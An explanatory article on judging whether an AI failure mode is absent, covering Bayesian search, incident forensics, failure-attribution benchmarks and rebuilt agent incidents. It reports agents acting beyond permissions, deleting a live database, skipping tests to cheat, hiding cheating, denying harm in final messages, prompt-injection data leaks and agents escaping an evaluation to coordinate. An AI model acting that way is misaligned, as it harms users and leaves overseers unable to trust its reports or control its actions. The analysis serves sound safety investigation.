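# Unexplained AI incidents and the conclusion that a failure mode is absent

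## What it means to call a failure mode absent

A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail, such as a software fault that opens a car's throttle or an AI agent acting outside its permissions. When accidents or malfunctions happen, investigators at a manufacturer, safety agency or testing laboratory try to find out which failure mode produced each one. They usually explain most of the incidents but not all of them. Someone then has to decide what all the incidents, explained and unexplained, show about a failure mode that people suspected but no one caught. Car regulators, air accident investigators and medical statisticians faced this problem long before anyone was evaluating AI systems, and they have done most of the careful thinking about it.

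In a hypothetical case, an evaluator is reviewing an AI agent that manages a company's files. In 20,000 runs, the agent has destroyed or altered something it should have left alone 40 times. The review was prompted by concern that the agent sometimes finds a stray password and uses it to reach files outside its permissions. The evaluator traces 34 of the failures to vague instructions, a bug in the tool that moves files, or a wrong path in a configuration file, and none of them to a stray password. The logs don't have enough detail to explain the other six. Her client wants a yes or no answer on whether the agent has this failure mode.

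The 40 failures make up the incident record, the collection of reported or logged failures from which an investigator draws conclusions. An attribution is the finding that a particular cause produced a particular incident. The 34 incidents with an attribution are resolved cases, and the six that still lack one after investigation are unexplained cases. A failure that nobody has investigated yet is open. The 20,000 runs are the exposure, the amount of use during which the failure could have occurred; for a car, it would be miles driven. A trace is evidence an investigator would expect the failure to leave, here a log entry for a login with the stray password. Detection probability is the chance that somebody would have recorded and recognised the failure if it had occurred. The login might not be logged, or a reviewer might mistake the log entry for a routine one.

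### Four different claims

"The mode is absent" can mean at least four things, and evidence that settles one of them may have little bearing on another.

| Claim | What would establish it | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attribution: no investigator attributed a case to the mode | The list of findings | True |
| Non-causation: the mode did not cause these incidents | For every incident, either another cause sufficient on its own or the lack of a trace that the mode would have had to leave | Open for at least six incidents |
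| Rarity: the mode occurs less often than a stated rate | Exposure, a count of possible occurrences and a detection probability | Within reach for some rates |
| Impossibility: the system cannot fail in this way | An argument from the design, checked against the system as built | Out of reach of the incident record |

Non-attribution is a weak claim because it describes only what investigators wrote down. It would be just as true if the evaluator had never thought about passwords. An agency can also close a case, meaning that it stops investigating, without establishing anything stronger.

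Non-causation is the claim that the failure mode caused none of the 40 past events, so she has to rule it out for each one. She can't do that for the six with thin logs. Even the 34 resolved cases need a second look, because the cause identified may be only part of the explanation. For example, a vague instruction may explain why the agent deleted the wrong folder but not how it got into that folder.

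A failure mode's rarity depends on how often it occurs across all runs, so knowing whether it caused particular failures doesn't settle whether it is rare, or vice versa. If the mode caused all six unexplained failures, its rate would be six in 20,000 runs, or 0.03%. A client who tolerates one in 1,000 might still call that rare enough (leaving aside sampling error and failures that were never logged). Even if better logs showed that the mode caused none of the 40 failures, it could still cause one on the next run.

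No amount of incident data can show that a failure mode is impossible. Suppose 20,000 perfectly logged runs contain no stray password. A mode that occurs once in 1,000 runs would almost certainly have appeared, but one that occurs once in a million runs would have had a 98% chance of not appearing. More runs without a failure lower the upper limit on the failure rate but never to zero, and they sample only the conditions that users happened to create. Perhaps the agent fails only with a folder layout that no customer has yet had. A fact about how the system is built could support a claim of impossibility. If the agent runs on a machine where no password opens anything outside its own folder, the argument for impossibility needs no incident record, but it does depend on the engineers having built the machine as designed and not changed it since.

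Officials sometimes replace one of these claims with another. In February 2011 the US government announced the results of a ten-month study of Toyota cars that had accelerated without their drivers intending it. CNNMoney (2011) quoted the Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." The press release, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) keeps online, also quotes Michael Kirsch, a principal engineer at NASA, whose staff had done much of the work, as saying that "NASA found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations." LaHood denied that an electronic cause exists, while Kirsch reported that a search had found no evidence of one. The engineers' own report, NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), was more cautious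 still. In a passage that IEEE Spectrum quoted, they wrote that their failure to find proof of an electronic cause did not mean that it could not occur.

The search was serious, and its parts bear on different claims. The engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of software code, which is the kind of evidence an impossibility claim needs, because a design flaw in the software would be in every car that ran it. They also examined nine cars whose drivers had complained, according to MPR News' *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas* (2011). Nine is a very small sample for finding a hardware fault in individual vehicles. If one complaint car in 100 had such a fault, a random sample of nine would include one only about 9% of the time. LaHood may still have been right about Toyotas, but he claimed more than his engineers did.

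### What an empty search is worth

The usual warning against this inference is "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which the medical statisticians Altman and Bland used as the title of a 1995 paper. The paper criticizes the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it merely failed to reach statistical significance. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although its planning calculation had called for 1,800. It had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference its investigators cared about was real. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval still allowed a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Such misreadings also made doctors slow to appreciate clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials reached significance, but the pooled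 data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

Taken literally, though, the slogan is false in most cases of interest. The argument comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, and *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) sets it out in reply to him. It rests on the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. If a stray-password login is more probable when the failure mode exists than when it doesn't, then finding no such login is more probable when the mode doesn't exist. So if a search could have produced evidence for the mode, finding nothing must count at least a little against it. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as a warning that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

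Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of an observation, gives the amount. Write $p$ for the probability, before the search, that the mode exists, and $d$ for the detection probability, which for a search is the chance of finding the mode if it is there. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. After an empty search,

$$P(\text{mode exists} \mid \text{empty search}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

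Suppose the evaluator puts the chance that her agent has the failure mode at 20%. She stages test runs with passwords within easy reach, which she judges would expose the mode, if present, nine times in ten. If the runs expose nothing, the formula gives a remaining chance of 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. If the runs would have exposed the mode only three times in ten, it gives 0.14/0.94, or 14.9%. Among 1,000 such agents, 200 would have the mode. The better runs would catch 180 of them and leave 20 among the 820 agents that look clean, while the weaker runs would catch 60 and leave 140 among 940.

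The bleeding trial provided weaker evidence than the poor search. A test at the conventional threshold produces a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference, and this trial had about the same chance of producing one when the difference was real. Its "negative" result was therefore roughly as probable either way and should not have changed anyone's mind. The slogan is literally true in this case, which is perhaps why it appeals more to people who read clinical trials than to philosophers.

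Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, lists the conditions for treating an empty search as evidence of absence. The reasoner must not already be certain that the thing exists, the trace must be more probable if the thing exists than if it doesn't, and the reasoner must take everything known into account. He illustrates the last condition with a cabin in the snow, where finding no bear tracks outside is normally evidence that no bear has been there, but not if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is also staying at the cabin. An evaluator would be in the same position if a stray password also let the agent overwrite its own logs. Stephens adds that someone must have looked for the trace.

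Calling a failure mode absent also requires having searched records that cover the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conference, where a complete index of main-track papers cannot show that no paper in any track had a certain title. The paper tested three language models on 5,000 synthetic questions about items missing from a record. Some of the records covered the question and others did not. Without special instructions, the models answered "no" on inadequate records between 37% and 76% of the time. When the type of source was the only sign that a record was partial, they correctly withheld judgment in at most 28% of cases, even with the task's rule spelled out. All three were small or inexpensive models, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems. They are still a reason for care when an evaluator asks a model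 whether a certain failure appears in a set of incident logs.

So a lot depends on the detection probability, $d$, and often nobody agrees on its value. Strevens thinks this is the real complaint behind the slogan. Everyone can accept that an empty search points towards absence, but without an agreed value for $d$ they cannot tell whether the thing never existed or they have not looked nearly hard enough.

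The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how an error in $d$ can mislead people who do everything else properly. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the probability map they drew up for the French investigators after two years of failed searches. They began with 75,000 possible positions for the wreck. For each unsuccessful search, they multiplied the weight of every position by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. This applies the formula above to many hypotheses at once. In one search, ships had listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders. Allowing for sensor performance and for beacons destroyed in the crash, Stone and colleagues put the chance of hearing at least one beacon within range at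 0.77, so positions near the ships' tracks kept only 23% of their weight relative to the rest.

The wreck was in the area that the ships had covered. A recovered beacon gave no signal when the investigators connected it to a fully charged battery, and both beacons had probably failed on impact. Stone and colleagues had suspected this and had drawn a second map assuming that the beacons were dead. The wreck was in one of that map's high-probability areas. They later wrote that they should have treated beacon failure and location as a joint problem.

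The same allowance applies to the evaluator. If there is a 30% chance that nothing was recording logins during her staged runs, her detection probability falls from 90% to 63%, and the empty search leaves an 8.5% probability that the mode is present, instead of 2.4%. Detection probability also falls as the mode gets rarer. For a version that occurs once in a million runs, a perfectly logged and clean record of 20,000 runs has a $d$ of 2%, which lowers her probability that the mode is present only from 20% to 19.7%. A low figure such as 2.4% therefore applies only to a mode common enough for the search to have found it, and does not rule out a rarer version.

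With incident data, the natural way to claim that a failure is rare is to give an upper bound, which is the highest frequency of the failure that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Like the confidence interval in a trial, it shows which possibilities remain open. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) discusses a study that concluded that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections, even though its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

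### Why an unexplained case is not an empty search

In each of the evaluator's six unexplained failures, files went missing, and the failure mode is still a possible cause. These cases therefore differ from a search that found nothing, which would turn up no event that needs the mode to explain it.

One problem is that the six unexplained failures leave her only 34 in which she could have found the mode. Strevens sets aside the case of a fossil expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the dig, because a search that never took place is no evidence of anything. A log too thin to show a login is much closer to that case than to a dig that found no fossils. If the logs were thin for reasons unrelated to the cause of the failure, a mode behind exactly one of the 40 failures had a 15% chance of being among the six. Her review could then have caught it at most 85% of the time, however careful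 she was with the other 34. If the mode itself disrupts logging, all of its incidents would be among the six, and the 34 explained cases would be no evidence that it is absent.

The six unexplained failures may also be evidence that the agent has the mode, which is easiest to see in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The staged runs had a 90% chance of detecting the mode if the agent had it, so finding nothing multiplies those odds by one tenth, to 1 to 40, which is the same 2.4% as before. If six such failures are three times as probable when the agent has the mode as when it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 40 and the probability rises to 7%. If they are ten times as probable, the probability returns to 20%, because the unexplained failures cancel the evidence from the staged runs.

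That multiplier should depend on how many unexplained failures an agent without the mode would have produced. If reviews of similar agents, with similar logs, regularly leave six cases in 40 unexplained, the multiplier is close to one and the six cases are weak evidence either way. If such reviews normally explain every case, six is far more than she should expect from an agent without the mode. She cannot tell which of these holds from the 40 failures alone.

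## How an AI incident ends up without a known cause

To judge whether six unexplained failures in 40 is a lot, we need to know how investigations normally end without a known cause. There is no agreed procedure for investigating AI incidents, but two papers describe how to do it in enough detail to follow. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list possible causes of an agent incident and the records an investigator would need to check each one. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe the steps of an investigation in order and how they change with the investigator's access to the system. They present their procedure as an initial framework and have not tried it on a body of real investigations.

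### From the first report to an attribution

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a hypothetical incident. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant that runs on another company's model, searches the firm's document store and can execute transactions. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction.

The firm first has to preserve the evidence that will disappear soonest. The next request may overwrite the memory of the chips that run the model. The full text that the model received, including its standing instructions and any retrieved documents, is usually lost when the request ends unless the firm logged it. Logs last longer, and so does the document store, although its contents keep changing. The model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data last longest. The firm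 can copy and timestamp whatever it holds. But much of the short-lived evidence survives only if someone turned on recording before the incident, and the model's provider holds the weights and training data. The party harmed first is therefore often the least able to get the evidence that would explain the incident.

The investigators then reconstruct the sequence of events: what the client asked, which documents the assistant retrieved, which tools it used and whether the firm's policy checks ran. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model, because the software around the model can also cause failures. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because that software did not pass it all the error messages.

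Once investigators know the sequence of events, they list candidate causes. For the financial assistant, these include poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, a model update, a weak check on transactions, and prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read. The list should also include the possibility that there was no attack and the system produced a harmful output while working normally. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (such as training and standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors, which are visible lapses in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. All three can combine to produce a single incident. When a prompt injection makes an agent leak private data, poor filtering is a system factor, the malicious web page is a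 contextual factor, and treating the page's text as a command is a cognitive error.

Investigators then need to test each candidate cause. They can check the log of changes to the model for an update shortly before the first bad output, and check a record of the text the model read for an injection. They can also replay the event with one factor changed. In the invented case, the firm does this and finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the steering.

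The last step is to attribute the incident to a cause with a stated level of confidence. The provider, the firm and an outside regulator all investigate and reach different conclusions.

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, with full access to the model | Weights, training data and training settings, as well as deployment records | Poisoned training examples are linked to the steering | High |
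| Firm, with partial access | Prompts, logs, document store, tool calls and policy checks | The suspicious document does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator, with no access | Outputs, the reported version number and whatever the others hand over | The harmful pattern is systematic, but it could come from the model or from its inputs | Low |

The grades are verbal labels, not probabilities, and even "high" should be read with some caution. Methods for tracing a behaviour back to particular training examples are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indications of a cause, not automatic proof. If the three had worked separately, the provider would have recorded the incident as resolved and the regulator would have recorded it as unexplained, so a count of unexplained cases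 partly reflects how much access the investigators had.

### What makes AI cases hard to resolve

Logs are often missing because companies delete them, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing by default for some approved customers. If a complaint arrives six weeks after the event, there may be no log.

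The model may also have changed since the incident. A provider can update or retire a model without telling anyone, and in the invented case the regulator learns of an update only after preserving its transcripts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without that link, an outside investigator has to assume the model she is testing is the one that failed.

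An unchanged system can behave differently when it repeats a task. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran an unchanged customer-service agent three times on 114 test tasks, 83 of which it had originally failed. On average, 12% of the failures became successes. The overall success rate implies that about 27% of the original successes became failures. So if an investigator removes a suspected cause, reruns the task once and sees it succeed, the success may be due to chance.

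Several causes can also act together. In the same work, Yuan and colleagues swapped five parts of the agent's setup, including its policy text and its instructions, for alternative versions. Swapping a part changed the outcome of a task 11% of the time when done alone and 31% of the time when done alongside other swaps. In 515 pairings of a task and a part, the swap changed the outcome in at least one combination. Testing one part at a time would have missed 89% of these pairings. An investigator who tests each part separately could therefore easily rule out every part of a joint cause.

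Something like this may have happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had the training data, the model and the records of its changes. But according to Ezell and colleagues, it could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might together have made the model flattering.

Many agents write out their reasoning before acting, and this text is sometimes very informative about the cause of an incident. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and that training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An admission of cheating is a good lead for investigators, but an innocent explanation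 is weaker evidence, because a model could write the same explanation whether or not it was true. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) makes the wider point that the causes of an AI system's behaviour are hard to determine from what an observer can see.

### Four kinds of unexplained case

"Unexplained" covers at least four situations, and they do not bear equally on a claim that a failure mode is absent.

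Some incidents have no known cause because the evidence was lost or never recorded. The evaluator's six failures with sparse logs are examples. We can infer little about the cause from the missing evidence, unless the failure mode itself disrupts logging.

In other incidents, several causes are still possible. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The two causes need different fixes. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, keeps a "multi-cause or unknown label" for cases where replay cannot isolate a cause. Such a case threatens a claim that a failure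 mode is absent only if that mode is still among the possible causes.

Some incidents may not have happened as reported. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm. In testing, the grader may be wrong. *CARE* keeps the version of the grading model with the evidence for each failure, and warns against teaching an agent to work around a miscalibrated grader. A real failure can also come from something other than the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. If an event never took place, no failure mode is needed to explain it. But doubting a report also requires evidence. Otherwise, an investigator could defend any claim that a failure mode is absent by dismissing the reports that contradict it.

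Unexplained incidents count most against a claim that a failure mode is absent when the evidence is complete and the investigators still find no cause. With that evidence, they could have found a familiar cause but did not. Either they made a mistake, or the cause is one that their records and their list of possible causes do not cover. A poorly understood failure mode is a plausible cause of that kind.

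The chance that an unexplained failure came from a suspected failure mode depends on why the failure is unexplained. Suppose the mode exists and causes 40 of every 1,000 file failures, while ordinary causes account for the other 960. If logs go missing at random, a failure with a missing log has a 4% chance of having come from the mode, the same as any other failure. Now suppose the logs are complete, but investigators miss an ordinary cause 5% of the time and the suspected mode 90% of the time, because it looks like normal operation. They will leave 48 ordinary failures and 36 of the mode's failures unexplained, so the chance that an unexplained failure came from the mode is 36 in 84, or 43%.

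That reasoning does not apply if the failure mode would necessarily have left a trace, such as a login with a stray password, and the complete record contains none. The incident then points to a cause that is not on the evaluator's list.

Evidence also has to cover every candidate cause to count as complete. The financial firm had good records of its own system. It ruled out the suspicious document and found the policy checks in order, so the case could have looked to the firm like one with complete evidence and no identifiable cause. The cause was in the training data, which the firm could not see.

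### How often attributions are right

Wrong attributions also matter, because an evaluator who has blamed a failure on a vague instruction will stop examining it. To measure how often attributions are right, researchers have mainly asked language models to diagnose failed runs and compared their answers with those of human experts.

The field's main test, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), covers 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, three experts identified the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. The best automated methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%.

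Newer models do much better, though not well enough to rely on. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the same kind of failure. On short runs, which average nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best at identifying the exact step, with 52% correct. On long runs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 39%. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the short runs and 82% of the long ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the 39% would be 11 correct answers out of 28, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 58%. Purpose-built methods score similarly. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46% on short runs and 29% on long ones, and Yuan and colleagues report 48% and 26%, but the models and test conditions differ too much for close comparison.

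Naming the agent that failed is much easier than finding the step where it went wrong, and it can be mistaken for a diagnosis. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the older model GPT-4o picked the right agent in 60% of long runs but the right step in 7%. An investigation team that checked only the agent would accept many answers that named the wrong step, and the fault would stay in place.

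The models' internal activity may contain information about the failing step that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the failing step from the internal activity of seven small open models. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the classifier was right on 48% of short runs, while the model's own answer was right on 13%. Part of the gap could be because the classifiers, unlike the prompted models, had learned from labelled examples.

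The experts' answers are also open to dispute. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their own first answers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured agreement among three experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. Some of this disagreement is legitimate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step at which a run first went wrong from the step whose correction would have saved it, which may be different. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the experts' differing answers as information about the failure instead of forcing a consensus.

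Zhang and colleagues required exactly one right answer for every failure in their set. Their experts talked until they agreed, and where several mistakes were decisive they chose the earliest. Because "unknown" is never the right answer, a model can score well on the test without being able to recognise a case it cannot resolve, which is what an investigator of unexplained incidents most needs to do.

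The method of Yuan and colleagues can return "unresolved" when the evidence for every candidate is too weak. Its task is also easier, because it chooses among five known parts of the system. In 81% of failures, its first choice was a change that helped, compared with 41% for a language model given the same list and 37% for picking at random. A short list makes diagnosis far more accurate if it includes the true cause, but if it doesn't, the best possible answer is "unresolved".

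### Cause labels in incident databases

The evaluator wants to know what share of AI incidents usually goes unexplained. Incident databases are the obvious source, but their cause labels were mostly not designed to measure this.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the schemes used to classify incidents. The AI Incident Database hosts several, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. One, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records technical causes and marks each as "known" or "potential". Counting the "potential" labels would not give the share of unknown causes, because a well-supported suspicion and a bare guess would get the same label. The review's main text gives no such share for any database. The labels also depend on public reports, which rarely include logs. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that made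 offensive remarks about minorities. One classification attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", meaning skewed data, but more detailed records might have shown whether the instructions given to human raters were to blame.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label the same database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. On what the tracker calls causal labels, all eight models matched the experts' agreed answers more often than the two experts had matched each other. But these labels cover things like which stage of a system's life the harm came from and whether anyone intended it. A model can get both right from a news report even if the report doesn't explain what went wrong inside the system.

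The comparison also favours the models somewhat. They were compared with a consensus that the two reviewers reached after discussion, while the human baseline was the reviewers' agreement with each other before it. When two people disagree and then settle on one of their answers, each person's original answers will usually be closer to the settled ones than to the other person's. The experts themselves were not very consistent on other labels. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect, which MIT rates as only "fair". On the risk categories of the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models initially agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Clearer instructions brought Claude Opus 4.6 up to the human baseline on all five sets of labels, but the researchers had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents.

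The evaluator has no proper figure to compare with her six unexplained failures in 40, or 15%. That rate seems unremarkable next to the 15% to 30% of answers that the experts were unsure of, but those experts had full transcripts and were unsure which step was decisive. She has thin logs and doesn't know what kind of failure she is looking at.

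## Rebuilding an incident to test its suspected cause

When the records of an incident don't show what caused it, an investigator can recreate the conditions, including the suspected cause, and watch for the same failure. To tell whether the failure would have happened anyway, she also needs a matched control, which is a second copy of the setup that lacks only the suspected cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to publicly reported failures of AI agents, using a system from Texas A&M University called ROGUE-AI. The system runs agents in both copies and compares how often they do harm.

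### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of the company SaaStr. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. According to the public account, the deletion happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

Wang and colleagues tested this account by rebuilding the situation offline. The agent's task is to fix a broken search in a demo application during a freeze on code changes. The hazard, meaning the suspected cause in the environment, is a set of software tests that use the live database. When the tests start, they recreate one of the database's tables, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the agent has the same task, but the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

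For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)],$$

where $h$ is the harm, $H$ is the presence of the hazard and $\neg H$ is its absence. The term $do(\cdot)$ means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of observing where it happens to occur. In ordinary incident records, a company that lets its tests use the live database may be careless in other ways too, and a comparison with more careful companies would mix up the effects. An investigator estimates $\tau_M$ by subtracting the share of control sessions that end in harm from the share of incident sessions that do.

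In the Replit rebuild, current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 66 incident sessions, so the estimated effect for that model is zero. The rebuild shows that a shared database is enough to make some agents lose live data during an ordinary task. It doesn't show that the original agent lost the data by running tests, which only Replit's logs could establish.

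A rebuild has to meet five conditions before its result counts as a test of the reported cause.

| Condition | What it requires | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some way of acting causes the harm when the hazard is present | A deliberately reckless script wipes the live records |
| Harm needs the hazard | No way of acting causes the harm in the control | The same script leaves the live records intact |
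| Minimal difference | The two copies differ only in the hazard | Only the database that the tests use is different |
| Natural path | An ordinary attempt at the task meets the hazard, with no stronger inducement than in the report | Running the tests is a normal way to check a fix |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps | The code freeze comes from the report, and the builder may add no rule, hint or pressure |

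If the hazard is reachable, the harm requires it and the difference is minimal, the gap between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect within the rebuild. Whether that effect bears on the original incident depends on the natural path and on fidelity to the report. These are harder to check because someone has to judge what an ordinary attempt looks like. In ROGUE-AI, a language model from a different company than the model that built the test makes that judgment.

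A program inspects the files, records and messages at the end of the session to determine whether harm occurred. It does not use the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

A replication has four possible outcomes. It is "supported" if the incident condition produced significantly more harm than the control, after a correction for testing many incidents at once. It is "suggestive" if the incident condition produced some harm but the difference was not significant, and "not reproduced" if it produced none. "No control" means there was harm but no finished control session to compare it with. With 15 sessions in each condition and no harm in the control, four harmful sessions give a p-value of 0.0498 before the correction, and five give 0.021. A "suggestive" result may therefore be a real effect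 that appeared in too few sessions to reach significance.

### What the rebuilt incidents produced

Wang and colleagues began with 253 incident records and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline had said that an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents from the verified records.

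Five current models ran each replication, usually three times per condition. Depending on the model, they did harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and in one of 549 control sessions. The tasks alone can't explain the failures, because the models so rarely did harm in the control sessions.

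The paper reports that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 96 of its 108 replications, or 89%. The main runs produced harm in 57, or 53%: 32 were classed as supported, 23 were suggestive, and two had no control. The researchers then returned to the 51 that were not reproduced. Older or weaker models did the harm in 23 of these without any change to the rebuild. Another 16 produced harm after amendments, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a missing detail of the product.

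The higher figure shows whether the reported cause could produce the harm in some agent, while 53% is closer to what today's agents would do. The researchers also kept trying until some model did harm or they ran out of permitted changes, which made finding harm more likely. They limited this bias by making every change to the controls as well. In five of the amended replications, GPT-4.1-mini did harm in at least half of its incident sessions and in none of 100 control sessions.

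Some of the successful replications are weaker evidence than their labels suggest. Seven replications that produced harm had no control that differed only in the hazard, and five of those seven were labeled supported. In two supported replications, a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. Excluding all of these would still leave at least 25 of the 32 supported results.

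The researchers also looked for the causes of individual failures. They took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again with one thing edited, such as an added warning or a removed request. An edit counted as a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. At least one edit passed this test in 118 sessions, and several did in 62. In 42 others, the model still acted harmfully with a warning directly in front of it, and 14 were slips that seldom recurred. The remaining 34 sessions, or 16%, fit none of these descriptions.

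That is close to the evaluator's six unexplained failures in 40, even though these researchers had complete logs, could replay any step and had planted the hazard themselves. The comparison is loose, because they were asking why a model took a certain step, and she is asking which failure mode was responsible. But it suggests that having about 15% of failures unexplained is not a sign of an exotic failure mode.

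### What "not reproduced" allows

If no session produces harm, the investigator can still put an upper bound on how often the rebuild would produce it. At 95% confidence, the paper's bound is about 20% after 15 clean sessions and about 11% after 30. The 15 sessions include three from each of five models, so the 20% bound applies to the average rate across the models. For a single model with three clean sessions, the same method gives a bound of 56%, a difference that matters when models vary as much as they did in the Replit rebuild.

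Both figures also apply only to the rebuild, which can behave very differently from the real system. EchoLeak was a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, yet the rebuild never produced the harm, even after the researchers had tried older models and looked for permissible changes. It would have been wrong to take that result as evidence that Copilot had no such flaw.

EchoLeak was one of 12 replications that failed. Seven others involved destructive actions or cloud systems, and their public reports gave the harmful command but little of the conversation before it. Three more were escapes from model evaluations, in which the agent had to take a step that nothing in its task called for. Other replications also failed at first because details were missing, and worked once someone supplied them. In four attacks that used hidden instructions, the product's interface loaded an image in the agent's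 reply, which sent private data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. A rebuild without that interface cannot leak data that way, whatever the model does.

A rebuilt incident may also lack the original model. Few reports name the model and its version, so ROGUE-AI ran current ones. In one incident, an agent sent $441,000 out of a cryptocurrency wallet. None of the five current models repeated the mistake, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, did. A regulator who tested only current models would not have reproduced the mistake and might have dismissed a correct explanation.

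Sometimes researchers can rebuild only part of an incident. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left the closed environment of a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had first coordinated on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues rebuilt that step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents without the key posted requests for it. When the same line instead listed a read-only copy of other material, none of the 70 agents posted. The escape depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, which an offline rebuild could not include. The result therefore supports an explanation of how the coordination started, but not of how the agents escaped.

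An investigator can check whether a clean result deserves much weight by running a reckless agent in the same rebuild. ROGUE-AI did this with an inexpensive model told to follow every instruction it came across. The model failed to do the harm in 44 of the 51 replications where current models had not reproduced the incident, but in only six of the 55 supported or suggestive ones. If even a reckless agent doesn't cause the harm, the rebuild may offer no way to cause it, and a careful agent's good behaviour there proves little.

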